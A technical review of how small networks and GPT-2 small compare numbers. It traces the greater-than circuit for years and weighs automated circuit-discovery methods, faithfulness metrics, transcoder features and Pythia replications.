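### A network with six weights

An even smaller network shows that a gap effect doesn't require attention. Shultz and colleagues trained networks with two number inputs, a constant input and two outputs, one for "left is larger" and one for "right is larger". In each network, six learned weights connect the inputs directly to the outputs. The training set was the 72 ordered pairs of different digits from 1 to 9, which the networks learned in about ten passes on average.

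In each network, the two weights leading from the numbers to an output became near opposites. If they are exactly β and −β, and the constant input has no effect, then:

left output = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(a − b)))

Here a is the left number and b is the right one. The function is the same as the attention weight above, with β in place of k. Its value is near 0.5 when the numbers are close and approaches 0 or 1 when they are far apart, so the network's error falls as the difference grows.

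To model reaction time, Shultz and colleagues fed the outputs repeatedly into two decision units until the units' totals differed by 0.9. If each cycle adds a tenth of each output and β is 1, comparing numbers that differ by 1 takes 20 cycles, and comparing numbers that differ by 8 takes 10. The trained networks also took fewer cycles when the numbers were further apart, which resembles the human distance effect.

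Errors and decision times also increased as the ratio of the two digits got closer to 1. But ratio and difference are closely correlated for single digits, and for a network that computes a − b, comparing 2 with 1 should be exactly as hard as comparing 9 with 8. The network's ratio effect therefore mostly reflects the difference between the digits.

A real ratio effect can appear for larger numbers, because the weights don't cancel exactly. In one network that Shultz and colleagues describe, the left output weights the left number by 1.4 and the right number by −1.22, while the right output weights them by −1 and 0.97. For 4000 on the left and 4100 on the right, the left output receives 1.4 × 4000 − 1.22 × 4100 = 598, and the right output receives 0.97 × 4100 − 4000 = −23, so the network wrongly picks 4000. With 4000 and 4300, both outputs receive large positive values and reach their maximum,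 so they don't indicate which number is larger.

With these weights, the network fails whenever the right-hand number is larger by less than about 15%, so slightly unbalanced weights can produce a ratio effect without any logarithmic code. The network would get about 8% of four-digit pairs wrong, close to the 7% average that Shultz and colleagues report for networks trained on single digits. The close match may be luck, since the weights come from one network.

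### What does not carry over to text

The six-weight network receives each number's size directly, as an activation of 6 for the digit 6, whereas a language model receives tokens and has to compute the size from them. The transformers that Gross and colleagues trained also receive tokens, but each of their numbers is a single token. If a model reads 39 and 41 one digit at a time, a head that attends most to the largest digit will attend most to the 9 in 39, even though 41 is the larger number.

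Copying the largest number also works only when the answer is the number itself. For "Is 1987 > 1923?", a head that attends to 1987 and copies it would raise the logit of 1987, but the correct answer is " Yes". A head could still help by passing on which number is larger, but the model would need further steps to turn this into an answer.

The range of numbers also matters. In the trained networks, the scores rise by about 78 between 0 and 63. If a head's scores rose by the same amount between 0 and 999, the slope would be only 0.078. The larger of two numbers would get 52% of the attention at a difference of 1, 69% at a difference of 10, and 98% at a difference of 50. Such a head could produce a distance effect over a much wider range of differences than the small networks show.

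Larger models also have MLPs and layer normalisation (a step that rescales the vectors), which Gross and colleagues left out. An MLP could amplify a small difference in attention into a confident answer. Gross and colleagues regard it as an open question whether their proofs can scale to such models.

Some text tasks don't contain two complete numbers for a head to select from. In Hanna and colleagues' war sentences, for example, the start year is the only complete number.

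## The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

To complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" correctly, GPT-2 small has to favor endings from 33 to 99 over those from 00 to 32. Hanna and colleagues worked out much of how it does this, down to single neurons in one layer. Researchers still build on their work. For example, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) takes its prompts and its description of the circuit's components from their paper.

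### What the prompts and scores can show

The start years end in 02 to 98. The prompt supplies the century of the end year, so only the last two digits matter. GPT-2 receives those digits as one token, so it has no separate digits to compare.

The tokeniser also limits which years the task can use. Multiples of 100 have their own tokens, so the token 17 is never followed by the token 00 in GPT-2's ordinary input. A low probability for 00 would therefore not be evidence about comparison. Hanna and colleagues excluded years with their own token. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining start year of each century so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong ending. The results therefore cover the less common years and leave out the twentieth century.

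GPT-2 can produce valid continuations even when the prompt doesn't end with the century. With the final 17 removed, valid continuations still received 94% of the probability on the model's 100 most likely tokens.

GPT-2's probability difference averaged 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 percentage points. Its cutoff sharpness, defined as p(YY+1) − p(YY−1), averaged 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The table compares these scores with those that three hypothetical strategies would get on start years spread evenly from 02 to 98.

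| Strategy | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 90 | 81% | 0% |
| Spread probability equally over all valid years | 100% | 5.3% |
| Always answer one year after the start | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small | 81.7% | 6.0% |

Cutoff sharpness is needed as a second score because a model that always answered 90 would match GPT-2's probability difference without comparing anything, but its cutoff sharpness would be zero. GPT-2's cutoff sharpness of 6.0% is slightly higher than a perfect comparison would score if it gave all valid years equal probability.

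GPT-2's most likely ending was valid for every prompt, and 98.6% of its top five endings were valid. Even a perfect model would have some invalid endings in its top five, because a start year of 98, for example, leaves only 99 valid. If the start years are evenly spread, this alone makes about 2% of the top five invalid. GPT-2's ranking therefore contains almost no comparison errors to sort by the gap between the two years.

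### Tracing the circuit backwards

Hanna and colleagues first looked for components that affect the logits directly. They path patched the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs one at a time, using prompts whose start year ended in 01, and recorded how much the probability difference fell. This covers every direct contribution, because the only other input to the logits, the embedding of the last token, contains no information about the start year.

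They then worked backwards from the logits. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11, and "head 9.1" means head 1 in layer 9.

1. On the direct route to the logits, MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 mattered most, along with head 9.1.
2. MLP 11 depended mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10.
3. MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11, so the researchers patched both routes together. It depended mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
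4. MLP 9 depended on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
5. MLP 8 depended on six heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

The search had to lead back to attention heads, because only they can bring the start year to the last position. Several of these heads also had weaker direct effects on the logits, so the researchers included those connections too.

A poster by Hanna and colleagues lists an eighth attention head, 6.1. In their paper, this head appears only in an extended circuit for a different prompt.

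The choice of 01 affects what the search can find. A corrupted component raises the probability of 31 wrong endings (02 to 32) when the start year is 32, but only four when it is 05. The search is therefore most sensitive to components that separate distant years. A component that only helped to separate 32 from 33 would change the probability of very few endings, so the search could easily miss it.

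### What each part contributes

From the last position, the heads in the circuit attend to the last two digits of the start year. The logit lens shows that for a start year of 1732, their output raises the logit of the token 32 more than that of any other token. The heads thus copy the start year to the position where the model makes its prediction. But 32 is a wrong answer, so the rest of the model has to outweigh this boost.

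Head 9.1 may also increase a number by one. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday. Gould and colleagues count a head as a successor head if it passes their test on more than half of the tokens. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports that head 9.1 in GPT-2 small has a successor score of 87.37 for numerals from 1 to 97. If the head behaves this way in the war sentences, it makes 33 more likely when the start year ends in 32. The closest valid year would then become more likely for a reason other than comparing sizes.

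The MLPs turn the copied year into a preference for later years. Each MLP can change the logits directly or by changing the input to later MLPs.

| MLP | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | smaller than its indirect effect | through MLPs 9, 10 and 11 |
| 9 | raises the years above the start year | through MLPs 10 and 11 |
| 10 | raises the years above the start year | through MLP 11 |
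| 11 | raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year | none, because no later layer reads its output |

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* groups MLPs 8 to 11 as components that directly make later years more likely. That description fits MLPs 9 to 11 better than MLP 8, which mainly provides input to the other three.

MLP 11 seems to limit the predicted length of the event. The circuit therefore mixes comparison with knowledge about durations, and studying the circuit in isolation is not enough to separate the two effects.

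The logit lens ignores the normalisation step before the logits, which could distort these patterns. Hanna and colleagues checked the results by patching each component's direct route and measuring the change in the actual logits. The patterns differed only in scale.

### How much of the model's performance the circuit keeps

In this test, only the circuit's connections carried information from the normal prompt, while the rest of the model received the 01 prompt, which pushed it towards wrong answers. The probability difference was still 72.7%, or 89% of the full model's score, so the circuit is mostly sufficient for the task.

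The reverse test gave the circuit the 01 prompt and the rest of the model the normal one. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the circuit is also necessary. The score is negative because the circuit still worked but used 01 as the start year. It therefore raised the probability of years after 01, most of which are too early for a typical prompt. Assuming two-digit years received all the probability, about 32% of it went to valid endings.

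Hanna and colleagues also tried other circuits of similar size and location. Circuits with no complete path from the start year through the heads and MLPs to the logits performed very badly. Those with at least one such path performed better the more components they shared with the original circuit, and sharing its MLPs made the biggest difference.

The circuit so far starts with the heads that read the start year. The researchers then added the components that prepare what those heads copy, mainly MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With these included, the circuit's probability difference was 71.5%.

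This larger circuit leaves out how the heads find the start year. The heads attend less to a start year that ends in 01, so the corrupt prompt changes where they attend as well as what they copy. Corrupting the inputs that control attention reduced performance by 15% relative to the smaller circuit, while corrupting the content that the heads copy eliminated performance.

Cutoff sharpness rose as the circuits lost accuracy, from 6.0% in the full model to 8% in the first circuit and 10.5% in the larger one. The circuits put more probability on the year just after the start year, or less on the year just before it, although they gave more probability to wrong endings in total. Most of the lost accuracy was therefore probably away from the cutoff. Grouping the lost probability by how far each ending is from the start year would show where it went.

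### Why one neuron can't make the comparison

Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. Hanna and colleagues patched the neurons of MLP 10 one at a time and found that most had almost no effect on the task. They then applied the logit lens to the neurons with the largest effects.

A neuron changes the logit of an ending y by:

contribution to y = g(YY) · u(y)

Here g(YY) is the neuron's activation for the start year YY, and u(y) is a fixed weight for each ending y, calculated by multiplying the neuron's row in W_out by W_U. The start year scales all the weights by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same.

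No single neuron can make the full comparison, because its activation only scales or flips a fixed pattern of boosts and penalties across the possible endings. An ending of 80 should get a boost for start years of both 20 and 60, so the neuron's activation must have the same sign for both. But an ending of 40 should get a boost for 20 and a penalty for 60, which requires opposite signs.

Several neurons together can. The following numbers are invented. Three neurons score four possible endings:

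| Neuron | Weight for 20 | Weight for 40 | Weight for 60 | Weight for 80 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | 1 for every start year |
| B | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 1 for start year 10, 0.5 for 30, otherwise 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 for start year 70, otherwise 0 |

Multiplying the weights by the activations and adding them up gives:

| Start year | Score for 20 | Score for 40 | Score for 60 | Score for 80 |
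|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| 30 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +2 |
| 50 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| 70 | −2 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

All the valid endings have positive scores and all the invalid ones have negative scores, although no neuron gets every case right by itself.

Some of the real neurons resemble these. The fourth most important neuron in MLP 10 always raises the scores of later years, like neuron A. The tenth lowers the score of every ending when the start year is in about the last ten years of the century. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for the others. The sum of the ten most important neurons roughly favours later years, with visible mistakes. The sum of the top 100 or 200 looks much more like the output of the whole MLP, and the score consistently rises between the start year and the year after it.

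A small number of neurons could make close years harder to separate. Suppose there are 100 start years and 100 endings, and the ideal score is +1 for every ending above the start year and −1 for every ending below it. The best approximation with ten neurons, measured by squared error, gives 0.20 to an ending one year above the start year and 0.87 to an ending five years above, and it reaches the full score before the difference is ten years. With 20 neurons, the score for a one-year difference rises to 0.39. A sum of a few fixed patterns can't produce a sharp step, so the score changes gradually around the start year. This would create a distance effect even if the model represented the numbers without noise.

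But this limit is unlikely to matter for GPT-2 on two-digit years, because a hundred neurons with suitable weights could produce the step exactly, and the circuit contains four MLPs. It could matter more for a model that has to compare thousands of numbers with few neurons.

### The order of the years in the hidden states

Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 represents the start years in order, whereas the calculation treats them as 100 unrelated labels. They applied principal component analysis to the vectors at the last position for prompts with different start years, and plotted them along the main directions of variation. The vectors entering MLP 8 ran clockwise around the plot in order of start year.

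The outputs of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, showed the same order, but those of head 7.8, which is outside it, did not. The order is already present in GPT-2's input embeddings for two-digit tokens, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. The heads therefore only have to bring that cluster together with the other numbers and copy the result to the last position.

When the researchers removed the main directions found by principal component analysis, GPT-2's performance changed little. They conclude that the model doesn't rely on these directions alone to compare years, though an ordered representation would be a natural basis for doing so.

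Removing a few directions can leave information about the start year elsewhere in the vectors, where the MLPs could still use it. A high probability difference could also overstate how much of the comparison survived. A model with no information about the start year would score about −2% if it spread its probability evenly from 00 to 99, but 81% if it always answered 90. If the removal made GPT-2 favour late years in general, the score could therefore stay high even though the model was comparing less. Cutoff sharpness is a better guide, because probabilities that didn't change with the start year would score close to zero unless they strongly favoured the very end of the century.

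### Where the circuit transfers and where it misfires

Hanna and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 uses the same components for other prompts. The table covers eight of these prompts, and YY again stands for the last two digits of the most recent complete number.

| Prompt | Valid answer | GPT-2's answer | Uses the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event started in 17YY and ended in 17… | above YY | above YY | yes |
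| A price ranges from 17YY to 17… dollars | above YY | above YY | yes |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17… | above YY | above YY | yes, with additions |
| An event ended in 17YY and started in 17… | below YY | above YY | yes |
| An event lasted from 7YY BC to 7… | below YY | above YY | yes |
| 17YY is smaller than 17… | above YY | YY itself | no |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16… | below YY | about evenly around YY | no |
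| 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17… | 05 | often one more than the last year | no |

In the first three prompts, the probability difference was at least 72%. The circuit preserved over 96% of performance on the first two, as measured by loss recovery. On the rising list of years, the original circuit kept only 67.8% of the full model's probability difference. Adding MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 raised this to 82.8%.

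The price example has nothing to do with dates, so the circuit can't just contain facts about how long wars last. However, it still receives numbers in the same format and answers with two digits.

The correct answer to each of the next two prompts is a smaller number. One prompt gives the year an event ended and needs the year it started, and the other uses years BC, which count down. GPT-2 still favours larger numbers. The researchers found that it uses the same components on these prompts and that corrupting them improved the answers, which is good evidence that the circuit causes the mistakes.

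GPT-2 tends to predict larger numbers even when neither direction is correct. Given a short list of random years from the same century, it mostly predicted a number above the last one. This tendency faded as the lists got longer and disappeared at 20 numbers, when about half of its predictions were smaller than the last number. The same circuit was responsible.

Whether GPT-2 uses the circuit thus depends on cues in the text that often come before a rising number, and the model responds wrongly to some of them. Given the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17", which states the relation directly, GPT-2 repeats the start year and relies on other heads and MLPs. The "greater-than" circuit is therefore closer to a mechanism for continuing upwards from a number. Even where it works, it doesn't compare two complete numbers, as a yes-or-no question requires.

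### Lookup table or general ability

GPT-2 could have memorised which endings may follow each start year. A complete table would have 97 rows, one for each start year from 02 to 98, and 100 columns, one for each two-digit ending. The neurons of one MLP could store it exactly. High accuracy alone can't rule out memorisation, because the training text may contain examples for most of the rows.

Hanna and colleagues place the circuit between memorisation and general mathematical ability. GPT-2 represents the years in order, which is evidence against a plain lookup table, since a table would work just as well with unordered years. But removing the main ordered directions has only a weak effect, which makes this argument less convincing. GPT-2 can use the mechanism for prices as well as wars, but it could also use a memorised table in several contexts. Even with a table, GPT-2 would have to recognise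 when the table applies and find the right number in the prompt, so its ability goes beyond recalling complete sentences.

Later work suggests an intermediate design. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) approximates MLP 10 with a separately trained network and finds a few units that respond to ranges of start years and raise the logits of later years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* finds some much narrower units, including one that contributes only when the start year is 11. Together, these units could form a lookup table that covers most years with broad ranges and a few with narrower entries. However, Goodfire found the unit for 11 by analyzing a prompt with the start year 1711, which made units specific to 11 easier to find.

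A more direct test would give the MLPs a vector halfway between the ones they receive for 40 and 50. If they use the order of the years, the cutoff should move to about 45. If they store separate rows, the output should look like a mixture of the two rows, with one step after 40 and another after 50. The MLPs might also combine a coarse order with some memorised cases, which could produce results in between.

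### What the probabilities can show about the gap

In the war sentences, the years closest to the start year on the valid side are among the most likely answers. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of a distance effect. But typical durations also favour these years, so the logit of an ending is roughly:

logit(y) = comparison(y − YY) + duration(y − YY) + familiarity(y)

The last term reflects how common a two-digit number is in general, and averaging over many start years largely removes it. The other two terms depend on the same difference, so averaging can't separate them.

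The margin between a later and an earlier ending, measured as a difference in log probability, can be a misleading guide to how well the model compares years. Suppose the start year is 1750 and the model gives 5% to 51 and 0.1% to 49, the endings one year on either side. The margin is ln(50), or 3.9. Suppose it also gives 0.2% to 95 and 0.05% to 05, the endings 45 years on either side. That margin is only ln(4), or 1.4. The drop may come entirely from the fact that few wars last 45 years, rather than from any difficulty in comparing distant years.

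Cutoff sharpness avoids this problem by always using a difference of one year, but it can't show how performance changes with the gap. It also subtracts one probability from the other, which is the wrong way to measure how well a model separates the two years. A model that gave 10% to the year after the start and 4% to the year before would have a sharpness of 6%, the same as a model that gave them 6% and 0%, even though the first model gives the wrong year 40% as much probability as the right one and the second gives it none.

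Invalid end years are a better test than valid ones of whether close numbers are harder for GPT-2. An event can't last a negative number of years, so durations don't explain why one invalid year would be more likely than another. If close numbers are harder, then when the start year ends in 32, GPT-2 should give 31 a higher probability than 12, after a correction for how common each number is. The sharp cutoff in the average probabilities suggests that any such effect is small, but a small effect in raw probabilities could still be large in logits.

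Changing the noun would help separate the two terms on the valid side. A siege is typically much shorter than a dynasty, but the comparison between 32 and 33 is the same for both. If the model's preference for 33 over 31 changes with the noun, then durations affect even the closest comparison. Goodfire leaves the noun's influence to future work.

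## How well the GPT-2 circuit holds up under other methods

Hanna and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, choosing at each step what to patch next. Other researchers have since written programs that search for circuits automatically. Testing these programs requires tasks with a known answer, and the year task became one of three standard ones, along with indirect object identification (completing "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary") and docstring completion (predicting the next variable name in a Python function's documentation).

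Most of these tests measure how well a program finds the same attention heads as the manual search. Agreement is good evidence for the circuit when the program works differently from the manual search. But if a program finds a useful head that the manual search missed, this scoring counts that as a mistake.

### Three ways to search

Conmy and colleagues' Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) removes edges. It treats the model as a graph in which edges connect each component to the later components that read its output. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, describe the procedure. ACDC starts at the logits and works backwards, repeating three steps for each edge:

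1. Replace the activation that passes along the edge with one from a corrupt prompt, or with zero.
2. Measure how much the model's output changes.
3. Remove the edge permanently if the change is below a chosen threshold.

The edges that ACDC keeps form the circuit. The search can take hours even on GPT-2 small, and the result depends on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. Suppose two heads both copy the start year to the last position, and either is enough for the model to answer correctly. Removing the first head changes almost nothing, so ACDC discards it. Removing the second then ruins the answer, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tested the second head first, it would keep the first head instead.

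Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed and colleagues, estimates the effect of every replacement from gradients:

estimated effect = (corrupt activation − normal activation) · gradient of the score

The gradient is how fast the score changes when the activation changes slightly. EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects of all the edges, but it assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate. Suppose the probability of a valid ending is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and one head raises x from 0 to 4. Removing the head lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.50, a drop of 0.48. Using the gradient at x = 4, EAP would estimate a drop of only 0.07. A later version of EAP averages gradients taken at several points between the two activations. With four evenly spaced points, it would estimate this drop correctly.

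Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, split activations into parts instead. For a head, the relevant part β is the difference between its output on the current prompt and its average output on a set of corrupt prompts. The rest is γ. The method then follows both parts through each later operation f:

f(β + γ) = β′ + γ′

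β′ contains the terms that depend only on β, and γ′ contains everything else. A head is important if its relevant part is still large when it reaches the logits. The program, which takes seconds rather than hours, keeps the most important heads and then looks for earlier heads that influence them.

Decomposition splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part that add up to the real activation, but how it divides them is partly a matter of convention. An attention head multiplies attention weights by the values it reads. If a weight and a value both equal 2 and half of each is relevant, the product is 4, and the decomposition rule counts 1 × 1 = 1 of it as relevant. Ablating the relevant halves would lower the product from 4 to 1, a loss of 3. The two methods can therefore disagree about which heads matter most.

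### What the searches recovered

O'Neill and Bui's own method finds heads without changing any activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each head's output using a limited set of features. They trained it on just ten prompts, half of them ordinary and half impossible, such as "The competition lasted from the year 1523 to the year 14". They then recorded which of 200 features was most active for each head on each prompt. A head scored highly if many of these features were recorded only on ordinary prompts.

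To test the resulting circuit, they replaced the activations of all heads outside it with those from a prompt whose start year ended in 01. The MLPs ran normally. The table shows averages over 100 prompts.

| Heads that keep their normal activations | Number | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 144 | 77.0% | 5.6% |
| Manual circuit | 9 | 71.3% | 5.5% |
| Autoencoder circuit | 29 | 76.5% | 5.8% |
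| Random heads | 29 | −37.9% | 0.0% |
| None | 0 | −40.3% | −0.1% |

The manual heads kept 93% of the full model's probability difference, while 29 random heads did hardly better than none. This strongly supports the manual circuit. The autoencoder circuit kept over 99% but needed 20 more heads.

O'Neill and Bui's circuit has a slightly lower probability difference than the full model, and its cutoff sharpness is only 0.2 points higher. Sharpness varied by about 8 points from prompt to prompt, so this increase is too small to support their claim that the circuit significantly surpasses the full model.

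Several of the extra heads are in layers 10 and 11. O'Neill and Bui suggest that these heads may only appear to do work that the MLPs do, because the autoencoder's input excludes MLP outputs. The heads may instead respond to the century. The impossible prompts differ from the ordinary ones in the century of the end year, so a head that detects the mismatch between 15 and 14 would score highly even if it had no role in comparing the last two digits. In a separate analysis, the autoencoder's features separated prompts by century almost perfectly but by year much less clearly.

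When O'Neill and Bui used start years ending in 01 as the negative examples, which would avoid the mismatch, the method matched the manual circuit less well. They think the circuit stays active on those prompts, because the model still has to predict an ending above 01.

Hsu and colleagues also searched only for attention heads and kept all the MLPs.

| Circuit | Probability difference | Correct guesses |
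|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.817 | 99.2% |
| Manual heads | 0.768 | 98.9% |
| Heads found by decomposition | 0.761 | 98.1% |

The paper doesn't list the heads that decomposition found, so the overlap with the manual circuit is unclear. If both sets were scored on the same prompts, they must differ by at least one head, because their scores differ.

They do report that their method ranks the manual heads above the others with an average ROC AUC of 97% over the three standard tasks. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen manual head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. If the figure for the year task is similar, roughly four of the 136 other heads rank above a typical manual head. The agreement is close, but a short list taken from the top of the ranking could still include several heads that aren't in the manual circuit. EAP was about as fast but slightly less accurate on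 the year task.

The "manual circuit" varies between papers. Hanna and colleagues' main circuit has seven heads, Hsu and colleagues use eight, including head 6.1, and O'Neill and Bui use nine. An automated method's measured accuracy can therefore depend on which version it is scored against.

### When different circuits score the same

A faithful circuit is sufficient for the task, but it may not be the only one. Suppose three heads each copy the start year, and any one of them is enough. Then there are three different one-head circuits, all perfectly faithful, and each leaves out two heads that do the same job.

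A second measure can detect this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define completeness as:

completeness = (score without the circuit − baseline) / (full score − baseline)

The baseline is the score with everything ablated. A complete circuit gets 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. In the example, each one-head circuit gets 1, the worst result, because the other two heads can still do the task.

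The manual circuit does well on completeness. When Hanna and colleagues corrupted the circuit and left the rest of the model alone, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. With O'Neill and Bui's −40.3% as the baseline, the completeness score is about 0.03. However, the test also corrupted the circuit's MLPs, so it doesn't rule out other heads that could supply those MLPs with the start year.

The disagreement about heads matters less because the heads mainly deliver the start year to the MLPs, so two circuits with different heads could rely on exactly the same comparison. Equal faithfulness wouldn't prove that they do, since faithfulness is an average over all endings, and a circuit could do worse than another near the start year but make up for it elsewhere. The nine manually identified heads kept nearly all of the cutoff sharpness, which is somewhat reassuring.

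### How the choice of ablation affects faithfulness

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers have to replace the activations of the components outside it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes several possible replacements, including zero, the component's average activation, and its activation on a corrupt prompt. There is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores can change substantially depending on the replacement.

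On the year task, the choice of replacement activations changes what a score means. With the 01 prompt, a circuit has to overcome a baseline of about −40%. Average activations carry no information about the particular start year, so the model's answer can't depend on that year. Its score could still be high, as it would be for a model that always answered 90. A score under average activations is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline.

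Hsu and colleagues used average activations and reported a baseline of −2.095, which can't be right because a probability difference can't be lower than −1. The same number appears in their results for docstring completion, so it may have been copied from there by mistake. Without a valid baseline, readers can't tell how much of the 0.768 for the manual heads comes from the heads themselves.

The result also depends on the formula used. Hanna and colleagues got 89% by dividing the circuit's score by the full model's. Subtracting the −40.3% baseline from both scores first would raise it to 93%.

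Despite these problems, the manual circuit's scores are fairly stable. As a simple share of the full model's score, it kept 89% in Hanna and colleagues' test, 93% in O'Neill and Bui's and 94% in Hsu and colleagues'. These tests also differ in their prompts, lists of heads and treatment of the MLPs, so they don't isolate the effect of the ablation, but they show that the result doesn't depend on one particular setup.

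Recent work on other tasks shows that the choice of replacement activations can have a large effect. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) normally uses activations from corrupt prompts. With average activations instead, two docstring circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The choice also affects which heads a search finds. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail on indirect object identification. Ablating one head at a time identified them with an AUC of 0.60 using zeros and 0.75 using averages. The AUC varied much less, from 0.94 to 0.97, for a method that first disables other heads.

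A more basic limitation, noted in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), is that patching from a paired prompt misses any component that behaves the same way on both prompts. Prompts with start years of 1732 and 1701, for example, have the same noun, century and wording, so a component that recognises the sentence as a span of years supplies the right activation even when it is outside the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore treats scores from this kind of patching as an upper bound on how well a circuit would do alone. The 89% is best read as measuring how well the circuit carries and uses the last two digits of the start year, given that the rest of the model has already recognised the task.

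For close numbers, a better corrupt prompt would change the start year by one. The ending 32 is valid after 1731 but not after 1732, while 33 is valid after both. An experimenter could patch components from one prompt into the other and measure the logit of 32 relative to that of 33. This would show which components set the cutoff between valid and invalid endings, including some that the 01 prompt can miss.

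### From neurons to transcoder features

The methods so far mostly test which heads belong in the circuit. Transcoders test the account of the MLPs. A transcoder is a wider network trained to reproduce an MLP's output with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time:

feature activations = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

output = W_dec · (feature activations) + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Researchers hope that each feature has a clearer meaning than a neuron, which often responds to several unrelated things.

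*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* found features in MLP 10 that respond to ranges of start years. It also gives a simple way to trace connections between features. A feature's contribution to a later feature at the same position is its activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its output vector and the later feature's input vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so we can separate what the model does with one start year from how its parts are connected in general.

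Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small. Each transcoder feature can write to its own layer and all later ones, and there are 49,152 features per layer, 16 times the number of neurons. Goodfire identified the features that mattered most for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and then varied the start year. The table describes some of the features it examined.

| Active for start years | Endings it raises | Endings it lowers |
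|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | above 12, especially above 60 | below 12 |
| Many, but not all | above 39, and some near 04 and 12 | some near 72 and 80 |
| 06 to 14 | about 10 to 30 | above 30 |
| 11 only | around 11 | none reported |
| Below 27 | low numbers | high numbers |
| Odd years | even numbers | odd numbers |
| Some years ending in 1 | numbers ending in 2 | none reported |

Another feature raises multiples of five and lowers numbers next to them, such as those ending in 4 or 6.

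Goodfire sees a broad similarity between the features and Hanna and colleagues' neurons, because both raise or lower columns of endings. But any feature or neuron would show this pattern, because the start year only scales its fixed weights. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the two methods found the same mechanism.

The most influential features hardly depend on the start year, whereas most of the neurons that Hanna and colleagues showed do. Other features are far narrower than those neurons. The feature for low start years favours low endings, which Goodfire calls seemingly incorrect for the task. It might reflect how long wars last, since a war that began in 1711 is more plausibly over by 1715 than in 1780. The feature for start years 06 to 14 fits this explanation, because it favours roughly the next 20 years and suppresses later ones.

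The parity feature can raise the cutoff sharpness score without making the model better at telling the year just before the start year from the year just after it. Those two years are either both even or both odd. For a start year of 11, the feature raises the logits of 10 and 12 by about the same amount, which multiplies both probabilities by about the same factor. If 12 was already more likely, this increases the difference between the two probabilities, and therefore the sharpness score, but leaves the logit difference about the same.

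It is uncertain how far the narrow features reflect GPT-2 itself, partly because Goodfire chose them using a single prompt. A very wide transcoder can also give small groups of inputs their own features even if the original MLP treats them as part of a broader range. In ordinary text, the feature for 11 becomes active before various numbers under 30, including timestamps and dates, so it isn't simply an entry in a table of war dates.

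Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) give a reason for caution in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they found that many features were close copies of single neurons. In late layers, such features typically accounted for about half or more of all activations. The remaining features varied more between training runs. In one comparison, a second run closely reproduced only about 13,000 of roughly 65,000 features, and 9,600 of the reproduced features matched a neuron.

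These models use a different type of MLP from GPT-2, so the proportions may not carry over. The obvious check is to train Goodfire's transcoder again from a different random start and see whether a feature for 11 reappears. If it doesn't, the feature is poor evidence that GPT-2 stores a separate rule for that year.

Neurons may also be better units of analysis than researchers once assumed. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. A similar number approximates GPT-2's MLP 10 on the year task. The neuron account is messier than a list of clearly labeled features, but it describes the model's actual parts rather than a transcoder's approximation of them.

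### The same task in Pythia

The circuit in GPT-2 small could be an accident of one training run. The Pythia models allow a broader test because they come in many sizes, with checkpoints saved throughout training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits for the year task and three others in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of text. The heads that played a given role could change during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

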